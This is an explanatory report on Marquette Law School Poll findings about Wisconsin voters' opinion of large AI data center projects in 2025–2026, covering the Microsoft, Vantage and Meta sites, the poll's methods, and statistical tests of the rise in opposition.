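# Wisconsin opinion on AI data centers in the Marquette Law School Poll, 2025–2026

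## Wisconsin's data center projects and the poll that asks about them

The Marquette Law School Poll is a regular survey of Wisconsin's registered voters that Marquette University's law school, in Milwaukee, has run since 2012. In October 2025 the pollsters asked whether the benefits of the large data centers that companies were proposing or building in the state were greater than the costs. The costs were greater, said 55% of voters, while 44% said the benefits were. When the pollsters asked nearly the same question in February 2026, 70% said the costs were greater and 29% said the benefits were, according to the Marquette Law School Poll (2026). Opposition has stayed high since then. It was 76% in July and 78% in August, according to WisBusiness' *Poll finds two-thirds of voters favor one-year ban on data center construction* (2026), and 74% in September.

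In Marquette University's *Insight from the Marquette Law School Poll Goes Beyond Election Contests*, the poll's director, Charles Franklin, calls the shift against data centers "one of the most sudden changes in public opinion" in the poll's 14 years. It came at the start of an election year, when companies had announced at least $20 billion of construction in the state. WisPolitics (2026) observed that by July politicians of both parties were repeating the critics' arguments. Opponents already led by 11 points in October, and opposition then rose most among Democrats (29 points), followed by independents (21 points), while Republicans hardly moved. A common summary wrongly says that opinion started out evenly split and that Republicans and independents then turned against the projects. Dislike of data centers does not necessarily decide votes. Martinez (2026) reported in *Wisconsin Voters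 Hate Data Centers, But May Not Affect Election* that only 5% of voters call them a top issue.

### What a large data center needs

A data center is a building or campus full of computers that store and process data. Wisconsin has roughly 40 to 50, most of them small facilities inside office or industrial buildings, according to USA Today Network's *Wisconsin data center boom will demand massive water, energy resources* (2026). In the last two years, the state has also drawn "hyperscale" campuses, which cover hundreds of acres and mostly serve artificial intelligence (AI). Developers like Wisconsin for its fresh water, cool air and fairly cheap land.

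After land, such a campus mainly needs electricity. Utilities measure demand in megawatts (MW), and a thousand megawatts make a gigawatt (GW). According to WisPolitics, a 730 MW power plant near Beloit can supply more than 550,000 homes. At that ratio, a 1.3 GW campus, the size of the one in Port Washington, would draw about as much as 980,000 homes. Published figures for a single site often differ because some cover only the computers (the "IT load") while others include cooling and everything else on the site. They may also cover only the first few buildings or everything a developer might eventually add.

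Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, which has to be removed. In a closed-loop system, water flows through pipes past the servers, releases the heat it picks up through chillers or heat exchangers, and recirculates, much as in a car radiator. The site needs little new water beyond top-ups for leaks and evaporation and, in some designs, an occasional flush. Evaporative cooling needs a steady supply because some of the water escapes as vapor. Dry cooling uses air.

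However, closed-loop cooling uses more electricity than methods that consume more water, and many power plants need water too. The USA Today Network cites research from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that attributes 90% to 93% of a data center's water footprint to electricity generation. Clean Wisconsin (2025), an environmental group, estimated how much water power plants would need to supply the first phase at Port Washington. If a gas plant with cooling towers supplied all the power, it would withdraw 20.2 million gallons a day. A nuclear plant that runs lake or river water through once would withdraw about 1.38 billion gallons a day but return nearly all of it, consuming about 8.4 million. These estimates assume that one type of plant supplies the whole campus around the clock. Wind and solar farms use almost no water, so the actual figure depends heavily on the mix of power sources.

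Wisconsin exempts qualified data centers from sales tax on many construction materials. The program cost the state $70 million in its first two years, according to The Center Square's *Wisconsin voters believe data center costs not worth the benefit* (2025). Cities can also create a tax incremental district, or TID, around a site. Taxes on the property value already there still go to the city, county and schools, while taxes on new value pay off the investments that supported the project, according to BizTimes. The new value joins the general tax base only after the district closes. Whether a TID counts as a subsidy depends largely on whether the money repays something like a water main that the whole town can use or a company's own building costs.

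### Microsoft in Mount Pleasant and Caledonia

Microsoft's campus in Mount Pleasant, a village of some 28,000 people in Racine County, is the furthest along. It stands on land that the village assembled for Foxconn, the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer. Mount Pleasant created a 3,921-acre tax district for the company in 2017, according to the village's *Tax Incremental District No. 5*. Foxconn had about 1,200 workers there at the start of 2025. It gave up its rights to part of the land so that Microsoft could buy it. Microsoft first planned a $1 billion campus on 315 acres, according to a Racine County fact sheet.

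The terms let Microsoft recover 42% of the property tax on its new construction each year, up to $5 million, Wisconsin Public Radio reported at the time of the sale. When the company sought more land in 2023, it asked for no further incentives. It also guaranteed another $1.4 billion of assessed value by 2028, according to the Racine County Economic Development Corporation (2023). The guarantee matters because the village had borrowed for roads and pipes based on Foxconn's plans.

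In autumn 2025 Microsoft was finishing the first data center, which it calls Fairwater, and had just announced a second for $4 billion. The first now runs with nearly 550 full-time staff, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Microsoft Finishes Constructing Mount Pleasant Data Center, Plans More* (2026). The second should be complete by 2028. In January 2026 the village board approved site plans for up to 15 more, which Microsoft could build over the next decade.

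It is hard to say how much power all this will take. WisPolitics gives about 450 MW for the first phase. FOX6 News' *Microsoft in Wisconsin; new $4B investment in Mount Pleasant datacenter* reports that Microsoft has said it might need 900 MW within a few years, about 16% of the capacity of the local utility, We Energies. *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*, by the research group Epoch AI, draws on satellite images, permits and company statements. It estimates 369 MW for the computers alone today and projects 2,263 MW by the middle of 2028. The 369 MW and 450 MW figures are roughly consistent, since cooling could easily account for the difference. The 2028 projection has nine more buildings opening about two years after grading began, much faster than the decade the village's approval allows for, so it is better read as a fast case than as a plan.

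Microsoft told the Milwaukee Journal Sentinel that the finished campus will use 8.44 million gallons of water a year and return about 6 million of them to the municipal system. Industrial Info Resources noted that the City of Racine projects an increase from 2.8 million to 8.4 million gallons a year. Foxconn had asked for 7 million gallons a *day*. Most of Microsoft's servers will use closed-loop cooling. A smaller fraction will use evaporative cooling when the temperature passes 85°F, which the company expects for less than 5% of the year, according to its regional fact sheet, Microsoft (2025).

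Microsoft's other Racine County plan, a campus on 244 acres of farm-zoned land in Caledonia, did not get that far. About 40 people spoke against it at a plan commission meeting in September 2025, but the commission approved the rezoning. The village board was due to consider it on October 14, but Microsoft withdrew on October 8, citing "community feedback", according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Citing Opposition, Microsoft Cancels Caledonia Data Center* (2025). Subsidies were not at issue, since the county executive said Microsoft had sought no local incentives. Village trustee Fran Martin objected that the board had too few details to vote on and that the process was secretive and rushed. In its *Village of Caledonia datacenter project overview* (2025), Microsoft called giving up the site a "healthy step" and promised to look for another nearby. Marquette's October survey began a week after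 the withdrawal.

### Port Washington

The largest of the projects is the Lighthouse campus in Port Washington, a small city on Lake Michigan about half an hour north of Milwaukee. Regional development groups had lined up almost 2,000 acres there, mostly farmland, for a microchip factory. When the chip bid failed, the mayor, Ted Neitzke, asked what else might go on the land, according to Ziehm's *How a $15B data center campus ended up in Port*. The eventual developer was Vantage Data Centers, based in Denver. Vantage owns 1,644 acres and is building on 672 of them, according to the Wisconsin Department of Natural Resources' *Port Washington Data Center Proposal*.

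In October 2025 the companies revealed that OpenAI and Oracle would use the campus and raised its price from $8 billion to more than $15 billion, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *ChatGPT Maker, Oracle Are Tenants of $15 Billion Port Washington Data Center* (2025). The campus is part of Stargate, the companies' $500 billion AI construction program. Casey (2026) reported in *At Port Washington Forum, Data Center Developers Face Skeptical Neighbors* that the project had 4,000 construction workers by September 2026 and that Vantage expected operations to begin "in and around 2028".

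Two very different power figures circulate for the Port Washington project. The four buildings need 1.3 GW, the figure officials gave when the city took up the plan. Vantage Data Centers' *Port Washington (Lighthouse)* lists 902 MW of computing load, which fits within that total. The other figure, 3.5 GW, is for a much bigger project, which Neitzke insists is not the one the city approved. Wisconsin Public Radio (2025) reported a Clean Wisconsin estimate of 3.9 GW for Port Washington and Mount Pleasant together, which only adds up with the 3.5 GW figure.

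Vantage has agreed to pay for 1,949 MW of new wind, solar and battery projects and to cover the cost of its power infrastructure through a special rate, according to the City of Port Washington's *Fact sheet* (2025). The city says that 70% of that capacity, about 1,360 MW, will serve the campus. That covers the campus's full 1.3 GW only when the projects run at or near maximum output. Solar panels produce nothing at night, so the campus will need other plants for many hours. The city implies this when it says that Vantage will "match" any non-renewable power with renewable energy.

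The campus will use up to 22,000 gallons of water on site on a peak day, about as much as 65 homes, according to the City of Port Washington's *Fact sheet* (2026). The city calls heavy water use perhaps the biggest misperception about the project. That seems right for the site itself, but the millions of gallons a day that Clean Wisconsin cites are used at power plants. Residents and officials who argue about "the water" may therefore be referring to different uses.

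Estimates of permanent jobs have changed. In early October 2025, Neitzke cited 508 jobs in operations and 10,852 during construction, which he expected to run in two phases through 2034. Two weeks later, after the tenants had been made public, Vantage expected about 330 people to work for Vantage itself and about 700 to work for OpenAI and Oracle.

The city created a tax incremental district (TID) that can last 20 years. Vantage pays up front for about $175 million of infrastructure, including water mains, sewers and a water tower, and the city reimburses it through the district, The Daily Reporter (2025) reported. A week earlier, The Daily Reporter (2025) had reported that the agreement also provided for $650,000 a year in new tax revenue from 2027. The Center Square described the proposal as $450 million in local property tax breaks. The city argues that Vantage carries the risk, and paying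 up front does shift risk to the company, but everyone else must wait until the district closes for the new taxes to reach the general budget in full.

The campus still lacks its main power connection. American Transmission Company, which owns the lines in eastern Wisconsin, applied to build a high-voltage line and five substations across four counties for more than $1.3 billion, with a target of December 2027, according to Wisconsin Watch (2026). On August 6, 2026, the Public Service Commission of Wisconsin, the state utility regulator, ruled the application incomplete because the company had changed it so much. The commission stressed in its *PSC Statement on Ozaukee County Distribution Interconnection Project* (2026) that this was not a denial, but a new application would start from the beginning. Once the commission accepts an application as complete, it has 180 days to decide and its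 chair can add another 180, so the 2027 target now looks hard to meet.

### Beaver Dam and other sites

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, is building the third campus in Beaver Dam, northwest of Milwaukee. It is smaller, at 700,000 square feet, will cost a little over $1 billion and is due to open in 2027, according to *Meta, state and local officials announce $1 billion data center investment* (2025) by WEDC, the state's economic development agency. Meta (2025) announced that it will spend nearly $200 million on power lines, substations and other grid work, and give $15 million to a utility fund that helps families with their energy bills.

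Beaver Dam's tax terms are arguably more generous to the company than Port Washington's. Besides the sales-tax exemption, the city created a tax incremental district and agreed to issue up to $110 million in developer-funded bonds. Only $10 million of that is for public infrastructure, and up to $100 million is for Meta's private project costs, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Meta to Invest $1 Billion on Beaver Dam Data Center* (2025). Mayor Bobbi Marck expects Meta to make up at least 15% of the city's tax base once the district closes, in 10 to 20 years.

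The protesters outside the announcement were angry mostly about the secrecy. The state and city had signed their agreements with a company using the alias Degas LLC, and Meta declined to say how much electricity it would use. After consumer and environmental groups complained, the utility, Alliant Energy, lifted redactions from its proposed contract, revealing a figure of up to 220 MW, a fraction of what the two bigger campuses need.

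| | Mount Pleasant | Port Washington | Beaver Dam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | 315 acres for the first center, per Wisconsin Public Radio | 672 acres, per Wisconsin DNR | more than 500 acres, per Wisconsin Public Radio |
| Electricity | about 450 MW in the first phase, per WisPolitics | 1.3 GW, per officials in The Daily Reporter | up to 220 MW, per Alliant's contract in WisPolitics |
| Water on site | 8.44 million gallons a year when complete, per Microsoft in USA Today Network | up to 22,000 gallons on a peak day, per City of Port Washington | none for cooling, per WEDC |
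| Construction jobs | more than 2,960 at peak, per Microsoft | more than 4,000, per City of Port Washington | more than 1,000 at peak, per Meta in WEDC |
| Permanent jobs | 800 with the second center, per Microsoft in Wisconsin Public Radio | about 1,000, per Vantage in Wisconsin Public Radio | more than 100, per Meta in WEDC |

Almost every number in the table comes from a company or government that wanted the project, and most are still forecasts. Such numbers can still be accurate. Microsoft's first center opened with slightly more staff than the 500 the company had forecast.

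Microsoft also has a development in Kenosha. A $1.6 billion proposal in Menomonie, in western Wisconsin, and a proposal in DeForest stalled or failed amid public opposition, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Latest Marquette Poll Finds Deep Skepticism of Data Centers and AI* (2026).

### The poll and its terms

Marquette's law school launched its poll for the 2012 elections, with Franklin as director. That year was an unusually good test for a Wisconsin pollster because the state held a recall election for governor in June as well as its usual contests. The last Marquette survey before the recall had Scott Walker ahead by seven points, and he won by seven. The law school was pleased, though both Franklin and the dean acknowledged that luck plays some part. Marquette University reports that Nate Silver, who founded the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, more recently rated the poll second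 among more than 500.

This strong record is mostly on elections, where the poll can be checked against the results. Answers to a question about costs and benefits can't be checked that way. The record is good reason to think that the poll reaches a fair cross-section of voters, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a particular question is a good one.

The poll's Wisconsin figures describe registered voters, whether or not they turn out. For some election questions, the poll also reports results for likely voters, the registered voters who say they are certain to vote or have already voted. Wisconsin does not register voters by party, so party identification is based on which party respondents say they identify with or lean toward. Independents are those who do not lean toward either party, so they are a small group.

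The margin of error is the range around a poll percentage that should contain the true figure in 95 of 100 samples. The February poll had 818 respondents and a margin of 4.3 points either way, so a result of 70% means roughly 66% to 74% of all registered voters. Smaller groups have wider margins, such as 6.3 points for the 394 Democratic primary voters in the same survey. The margin accounts only for chance in who ends up in the sample, not for the effect of question wording. The October question, unlike February's, mentioned that Microsoft had just dropped a data center after community opposition.

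## What the poll asked and what each survey found

### The question and its two wordings

The Marquette Law School Poll has used two versions of its cost-benefit question, which differ only in whether they mention Microsoft. Since February 2026 the pollsters have first told respondents, "There are several large data centers being proposed or under construction in Wisconsin." They then ask which of two statements comes closer to the respondent's opinion, "even if neither is exactly right". The choices are "The benefits of the data centers outweigh the costs" and "The costs of the data centers outweigh the benefits". In October 2025 the background sentence also said "though Microsoft recently announced it would not build one after facing community opposition". The poll published both versions with its February results.

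Marquette first asked about data centers in October, Franklin said in PBS Wisconsin's *Charles Franklin on an Early 2026 Poll of Wisconsin Voters* (2026). It therefore has no figure from before the Caledonia dispute, and the 55% may already reflect some reaction to it.

Answers can also depend on what comes just before a question. In February, respondents first picked the two most important benefits of data centers from a list of five, then the two most important costs from another list of five, judging by the order of the results in the Marquette Law School Poll's *Marquette Law School Supreme Court Poll February 11* (2026). Reading costs such as "Artificial intelligence (AI) is not something we should develop" just before the question could have made respondents think more about costs. But in March no such lists came right before the question, according to the Marquette Law School Poll's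 *Marquette Law School Supreme Court Poll March 11* (2026). Opposition was only a point lower, at 69%, so the lists probably made little difference.

### How the pollsters reach voters

Most respondents come from Wisconsin's voter registration list. In August 2026, 664 of the 891 did, according to the Marquette Law School Poll's *Marquette Law Poll finds Crowley leading Tiffany among likely voters* (2026). The other 227 came from the Opinion Panel, which the survey research company SSRS recruits from postal addresses across the state to take surveys online. The proportions were about the same in February and July, and in March 619 of 850 came from the list, according to SSRS's *Majorities of registered voters still undecided in Wisconsin Supreme Court race* (2026).

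Using both sources makes sense because the registration list covers almost exactly the right people, but a pollster can interview only those it can contact. A panel that starts from home addresses can reach some of the people whose phone numbers or email addresses are missing or out of date.

The term "registered voters" is slightly imprecise. According to the detailed August results from the Marquette Law School Poll (2026), 2% of respondents said they were not registered where they now live, and the pollsters kept those who planned to register. A group that small can hardly affect the statewide figures.

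Most respondents now answer online. In August, 797 did so and 94, about a tenth, spoke to a live interviewer by phone. The phone share was similar in February and lower in July, when 56 of 838 respondents answered by phone.

Phone respondents made up about 15% of the October sample after weighting, compared with 10% or 11% in February, based on the counts in the March data tables of the Marquette Law School Poll (2026). People sometimes answer differently by phone than online, but the effect on the data center result must be small. Even if phone respondents were 20 points less likely than online respondents to say that costs outweigh benefits, which would be a very large gap, switching 5% of the sample from phone to online would raise the share who say so by only one point, compared with the actual rise of 15 points.

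### Weighting

Some people are more willing to take surveys than others, so no raw sample matches the electorate exactly. Pollsters correct for this by weighting the responses. For example, if young voters were 15% of the electorate but only 10% of respondents, each young respondent would count as one and a half people and everyone else as slightly less than one.

Weighting makes a sample more representative but less precise, because a few heavily weighted people can move the result. The design effect measures this loss as the factor by which weighting increases an estimate's variance compared with a simple random sample of the same size. For a simple random sample, the margin of error on a percentage near 50 is about 98 divided by the square root of the number of respondents, or 3.4 points for February's 818 respondents. Marquette reported 4.3 points. Squaring the ratio of 4.3 to 3.4 gives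 a design effect of about 1.6, so the 818 weighted interviews were about as informative as 520 from a simple random sample.

The pollsters almost certainly weight by party, too, because the party mix varies less between surveys than it usually would by chance. The February, July and August samples were each 46% Republican, 42% Democratic and 13% independent, as were all the 2025 and 2026 surveys combined.

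Because the party mix is fixed, the rise in opposition can't have come from later samples that happened to include more Democrats. The fixed mix could be somewhat wrong, but that wouldn't matter much here. In August, 94% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans said the costs were greater, so moving two percentage points of the sample from Republicans to Democrats would have added only 0.6 points to the statewide result.

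### The results

The table gives every known result for the cost-benefit question. October's sample size comes from The Center Square. October's margin of error is an estimate based on the design effects of the other surveys, which range from about 1.5 to 1.8. Details for March and July 2026 come from the releases the Marquette Law School Poll published in those months.

| Interview dates | Voters who got the question | Margin of error (points) | Costs outweigh benefits | Benefits outweigh costs |
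|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 15–22, 2025 | 846 | about 4.3 (estimate) | 55% | 44% |
| February 11–19, 2026 | 818 | 4.3 | 70% | 29% |
| March 11–18, 2026 | 850 | 4.4 | 69% | 30% |
| July 8–16, 2026 | 838 | 4.5 | 76% | 22% |
| August 12–20, 2026 | about 446 of 891 | 5.7 | 78% | 21% |
| September 16–23, 2026 | – | – | 74% | – |

August's margin of error is wider because only half the sample got the question. The pollsters randomly split respondents in half to cover more subjects without lengthening the interview. Each half is still a fair sample of the state. Marquette's release said opposition had "inched up" from July to August, but two points is far too little to show a change with samples of this size. The same is true of the four-point dip in September.

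For September, Martinez reported only the share who said costs outweigh benefits. The two answers added up to 98% or 99% in every other survey, so about 24% or 25% of voters probably chose benefits.

Opposition seems to have risen in two steps, by 15 points between October and February and by another 7 between March and July. Since then it has stayed in the mid to high 70s. Marquette did not ask Wisconsin voters about data centers between October 22 and February 11, so most of the first rise could have come within a few weeks or gradually over the winter. Marquette surveyed the state in May, but the trend it published in July has no data center figure for that month, so the second rise can't be dated more closely either.

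It isn't clear whether the pollsters repeated the cost-benefit question before the November election. Their last pre-election survey ran from October 14 to 22, 2026, and included 818 registered voters. *Marquette Law School Poll finds Crowley at 51%, Tiffany 44%* (Conway, 2026) reports that more voters saw David Crowley, the Democratic candidate for governor, as doing more about data centers than saw his Republican opponent, Tom Tiffany, that way. Voters could answer that question without having a view on the costs and benefits of data centers. The main findings at the top of the release include no new cost-benefit result, so September's 74% is the latest figure in the series.

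### What a forced choice can measure

The question offers only two answers, so respondents can't say that benefits and costs are about equal. The phrase "even if neither is exactly right" encourages doubtful people to choose anyway. Nearly all respondents chose an answer, with 11 of 818 saying they didn't know in February and 6 of 850 in March.

This makes the question good at showing which way opinion leans and whether the balance is shifting. With almost no undecided voters, any gain for one side has to come from the other. Support for a candidate often grows because undecided voters make up their minds, but that can't explain the data center trend, at least in the published numbers, because voters without firm views were already counted on one side or the other in October.

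Few respondents answered "don't know," even though most had heard little or nothing about the subject. In February, 20% had read or heard a lot about the construction of data centers in Wisconsin, 62% had heard a little, and 18% had heard nothing. Nearly everyone in that last group still gave an opinion, and 73% of the group said the costs were greater, almost the same as the 74% among people who had heard a lot. Some of those who had heard nothing may have been drawing on their views of AI or big technology companies in general, and others may have been guessing.

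Many respondents decline to give an opinion when Marquette offers that option. In August, 61% said they hadn't heard enough about Josh Kaul, the state's attorney general, to have an opinion of him, even though he was in office and running for another term. A similar option on the data center question would surely lower the shares for both costs and benefits, though it is hard to say by how much or which would fall more.

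The question also doesn't measure how strongly people feel. When the pollsters ask about President Trump, respondents can approve or disapprove "strongly" or "somewhat", and most of those who disapprove do so strongly. The data center question has no such scale, so someone who thinks the costs are slightly greater counts the same as someone who wants every project stopped. A 15-point rise could therefore come from many people near the middle shifting their views slightly.

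The poll offers some evidence that many opponents have mixed views. In February, 70% of voters said the costs of data centers were greater than the benefits, but only 22% saw no benefits. Even if everyone who saw no benefits was an opponent, more than two-thirds of opponents named at least one benefit. In August, 78% of voters said the costs outweigh the benefits, while 67% favored a one-year ban on construction.

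The question also doesn't describe a particular project. It mentions "several large data centers" but not who would pay for the power lines, how much water a campus would use or how many people would work there. Such details can change people's answers considerably. In the February survey, 64% of voters favored deporting immigrants who are in the country illegally, but support fell to 40% when the pollsters specified immigrants who had lived in the country for years, had jobs and had no criminal record. Voters' opinions of a specific data center might likewise differ from their views on data centers in general, depending on the project's terms and how close it is to their homes.

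Marquette draws a new sample for each survey instead of re-interviewing the same people, so the results show only net change. If 20% of voters turned against data centers over the winter and 5% came to support them, the published figures would look the same as if 15% had turned against them and nobody had come to support them.

### The "even split" summary

The common summary of these results appears in a Wisconsin Radio Network report based on an interview with Franklin. The reporter paraphrased Franklin as saying that polling in 2025 had shown an even split on whether data centers were worth the cost. The reporter then quoted him as saying that this had become a "70-30 split" by February and again in March, with "opposition rising among Republicans and independents".

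The 70–30 figure is a fair rounding of 70–29 in February and 69–30 in March. The even split is wrong, because opponents led by 11 points in October. Chance would not easily explain a lead that large, since the margin of error on a lead is about twice the margin on each percentage, or roughly 9 points here.

The words "even split" are the reporter's, so it is hard to tell what Franklin said. One plausible explanation is that the reporter mistook similar results across parties for an even split among voters. In October, 53% of Republicans, 55% of independents and 56% of Democrats said the costs were greater, and Franklin told The Center Square at the time that there was "no difference by party".

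The part about Republicans and independents is Franklin's own wording and is partly right. By February, opposition had risen among independents but hardly at all among Republicans. Republican opposition then reached 62% in March, 9 points above October, so someone comparing those two months could say that opposition had risen in both groups.

The radio summary is misleading because it leaves out Democrats. All three groups started with nearly the same level of opposition, and Democrats moved furthest. Their opposition had reached 85% by February and was still at 77% in March. Someone who heard only the radio summary would conclude that Democrats had opposed data centers all along and that other voters had caught up with them.

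Franklin clearly knew this. When the February results came out, he recalled his October warning that party differences might appear on such a new issue and added, "I now rest my case", according to Marquette Wire's *New Marquette University Law School Poll shows polarization over national issues*. Marquette University's own account also reports the Democratic figures correctly. Perhaps Franklin was stressing in the radio interview that opposition wasn't confined to Democrats, which was true, and the short clip lost the context.

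The report also opens by saying that sentiment against AI and data centers "continues to grow". The two 2026 results it mentions for data centers don't show this, since opposition was a point lower in March than in February. Opposition had grown again by July.

CWB Radio's *New Marquette Law School Poll Regarding Data Centers* (2026), a story credited to the same radio network, contains a smaller mistake. It says that 45% of Republicans in the February poll thought the benefits were greater, compared with 24% of independents and 15% of Democrats. The last two numbers are right, but the Republican figure was 43%, and 45% was the October result. The reporter may have copied the wrong line of Marquette's table, which lists the two surveys one above the other. Or the reporter may have subtracted from 100 the 55% of Republicans who said the costs were greater, which the story reports correctly.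 That subtraction would leave out the 2% of Republicans who chose neither answer.

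## Testing whether the change is real

The share of voters who say the costs are greater could have risen from 55% to 70% without anyone changing their mind. The pollsters might by chance have reached more opponents in February than in October. Dropping the mention of Microsoft might have changed the answers, or opponents might have become more willing to take surveys. We can use statistical theory to calculate fairly exactly how likely chance alone is to produce such a rise, but judging the effects of wording and willingness to respond takes more guesswork.

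### October's half-sample

The calculation depends on how many people answered the question. In October, the pollsters asked a random half of the 846 registered voters they interviewed about data centers, so only half as many people answered as news reports, such as The Center Square's, suggested. Franklin (2025), in *Methodology*, lists data centers among the half-sample items and puts each half at 423 people, with a margin of error of 6.4 points. The survey's general margin of 4.5 points applies only to questions that all 846 answered.

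October's 55% comes from 423 respondents, so the share of all registered voters who thought the costs were greater could have been anywhere from about 49% to 61%. That view's 11-point lead has a margin of error of about 13 points. If voters had been evenly divided, about one in eleven surveys of this size would have shown either side leading by 11 points or more, so chance could explain the lead.

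WRN's *Marquette poll shows increased opposition to AI data centers* wrongly describes a result of 55 to 44 as an "even split", though Wisconsin voters as a whole could have been roughly evenly split at the time.

### How weighting reduces precision

February's published margin of error implied a design effect of about 1.6. SSRS, which conducts the interviews, calculated 1.57 for that poll (Franklin, 2026, *Methodology*) and 1.80 for October's.

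SSRS cites a paper by the statistician Leslie Kish, whose formula needs only the weights. The design effect is the number of respondents times the sum of the squared weights, divided by the square of the sum of the weights. If eight of a survey's ten respondents have a weight of 0.75 and the other two have a weight of 2, the weights add up to 10 and their squares add up to 12.5. The design effect is then 10 × 12.5 ÷ 100, or 1.25, so the ten interviews give the same precision as eight from a simple random sample. If everyone had the same weight, the design effect would be 1.

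By the same reasoning, October's 423 interviews were worth about 235, compared with about 520 in February.

Franklin's summaries at the front of the two methodology statements give the design effect as 1.34 for October and 1.27 for February. The first is the square root of 1.80, and the second is close to the square root of 1.57. Franklin's figures are the factors by which weighting widens the margin of error, while Kish's design effect is the factor by which it increases the variance. Using 1.34 in the formula below would make the October poll look more precise than it was.

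The true margins of error for 2026 are probably a little narrower than the published ones, because Kish's formula accounts for the precision lost to weighting but not the precision gained by fixing the party mix. Fixing the mix removes a source of random variation when Democrats and Republicans disagree strongly, as they have about data centers since February.

### From October to February

The standard error of a poll percentage is the typical distance that chance in sampling puts between it and the true figure. A margin of error is 1.96 standard errors. For one survey the formula is:

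standard error = √(design effect × p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share giving an answer, written as a fraction, and n is the number of respondents. The formula gives √(1.80 × 0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 423) = 0.032, or 3.2 percentage points, for October and √(1.57 × 0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 818) = 0.020, or 2.0 points, for February.

A change between two surveys is less certain than either result because both contain chance errors. But the errors don't simply add up. The two samples are independent, so sometimes the errors exaggerate the change and sometimes they partly cancel. The rule is to add the squares and take the square root:

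standard error of the change = √(3.2² + 2.0²) = 3.8 points

The 15-point rise therefore has a 95% range of 15 plus or minus 7.5 points, which runs from 7.5 to 22.5. The true rise could be half the published one or half as large again. (If all 846 people had answered in October, the standard error would have been about 3 points and the range about 9 to 21.)

That range is wide but far from zero. The rise is almost four standard errors. If opinion had stayed the same, a gap that large would appear in only about one pair of surveys in 10,000, so chance alone does not explain the rise.

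Readers can quickly make the same check using only the published margins, by squaring them, adding the squares and taking the square root. For October and February, √(6.4² + 4.3²) is 7.7, so a change of more than about eight points is too large to attribute to chance. The answer is slightly higher than 7.5 because pollsters calculate their margins for a result of 50%, where chance errors are largest.

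The direction of the change is much better established than its size. February's result probably wasn't due to an unlucky sample, since March's was only a point lower and all the later ones were higher. October's result can't be checked this way because Marquette has no other Wisconsin survey from 2025. If October's sample included too few opponents and the true figure was 58%, the rise to February was about 12 points, and every other comparison with October also overstates the change by three points. An error of that size would be ordinary for the October survey.

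### From February to September

The question wording has stayed the same since February, so the Microsoft clause doesn't affect comparisons among the 2026 surveys, but the changes between them are smaller. The table shows the results of applying the same formula to these changes, with design effects calculated from the published margins of error.

| Comparison | Change in opposition (points) | Standard error (points) | 95% range (points) |
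|---|---|---|---|
| October to February | +15 | 3.8 | +7.5 to +22.5 |
| February to July | +6 | 2.8 | +0.5 to +11.5 |
| February to August | +8 | 3.1 | +2 to +14 |
| July to August | +2 | 3.1 | −4 to +8 |
| February to September | +4 | about 2.8 | −1.5 to +9.5 |

The September row assumes that about 850 people answered the question, as in most of the other surveys. If only half that many did, the standard error would be about 3.4 points and the range would be wider.

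The Marquette Law School Poll asked July's question of all 838 respondents, according to its full results, and August's of about 446. The increase to August is therefore only slightly more convincing than the increase to July, even though it is larger. The August increase is about two and a half standard errors, which would occur by chance roughly once in 90 tries.

Comparing the August result with an early survey tends to exaggerate any rise a bit. August had the highest of the five results from 2026, and the highest result in a series is more likely than the others to have been pushed up by chance.

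Averaging the surveys avoids this. Opposition averaged 69.5% in February and March and 76% in July, August and September. The difference is 6.5 points with a standard error of about 2, so the true rise was probably between 3 and 10 points. This is good evidence that opposition rose a second time, with no change in the question. However, it depends heavily on July and August, because September's 74% alone would not be enough to tell whether opinion had moved since February.

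The small changes since July could mean that opinion has stopped moving or that it is still drifting by a few points in either direction.

### What the Microsoft clause could have done

None of these calculations can detect an effect of question wording. The October question included a clause saying that Microsoft had just dropped a data center after community opposition, and the February question did not. If that clause shifted the answers, a larger sample would not have removed the effect.

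There are decent arguments that the clause raised opposition. It mentioned people who objected and nobody in favor. Respondents who knew little about data centers might reasonably have assumed that the neighbors had good reasons, especially since one of the world's largest companies had given in to them. If so, opposition in October would have been below 55% with a neutral question, and the true rise over the winter was more than 15 points.

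But the clause could also have lowered opposition. It might have reassured people that a town can say no and that companies will listen, so the remaining projects seemed less forced on communities. It might also have reminded them that a town can lose jobs and tax revenue by opposing a project. And some people dislike protesters. If these effects were stronger than any that raised opposition, a neutral question would have found more than 55% opposition, and part of the rise came from the change in wording.

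The clause threatens the finding only if it lowered opposition, and the effect would have to be large. To explain the whole 15-point rise, it would have had to lower opposition to 55% when a neutral question would already have found 70%. It would have had to lower opposition by at least 7.5 points for the rest of the rise to be within the range of chance. If it lowered opposition by five points, voters' opposition still rose by about 10 points, with a range of roughly 2.5 to 17.5.

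### What other wording experiments show

Effects of that size do occur. In an experiment that the pollster Donald Rugg published in 1941, 46% of Americans said the country should "forbid" public speeches against democracy, while 62% of a similar group said it should not "allow" them. The General Social Survey has found for decades that far more Americans want higher spending on "assistance to the poor" than on "welfare".

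Both of these experiments changed the central words of the question, but the Microsoft clause only added news to the introduction and left the question and both answers unchanged. Adding the clause is more like telling respondents what other people think before asking for their own view. Experiments of that kind have found that some people move toward the side that seems to be winning and others toward the underdog, so they give no firm reason to expect that the clause pushed opinion in a particular direction.

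The gap between the results of Marquette's two deportation questions may not be a wording effect, because the longer question describes a different group of immigrants and people could reasonably answer it differently. In July, 53% supported deportation on the short version and 36% on the longer one, which asks about settled, working immigrants with no criminal record. The gap was even larger in February.

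The comparison is also weak because the same half of the sample seems to have answered both questions, judging by the counts in the July results. People who had just given a view on deportation in general could easily have taken the second question as an invitation to make exceptions. The 17-point gap is therefore a poor guide to how much a clause about Microsoft would change the answers.

### The test that would settle it

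Pollsters can measure a wording effect with a split-sample test, in which they randomly divide the respondents in a single survey and give each half a different version of the question. The halves differ only by chance and answer in the same week, so any difference in their answers beyond the margin of error can be attributed to the wording.

The Marquette Law School Poll came close to having such a test. Its October questionnaire split the sample at random and asked one half about data centers, but it asked the other half about voter registration and concealed handguns. Nobody knew then that the data center result would become so prominent.

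With 423 people in each half and October's design effect, such a test would have had a margin of error of about nine points on the difference between the two versions. It would probably have detected a 15-point effect but could easily have missed a five-point one.

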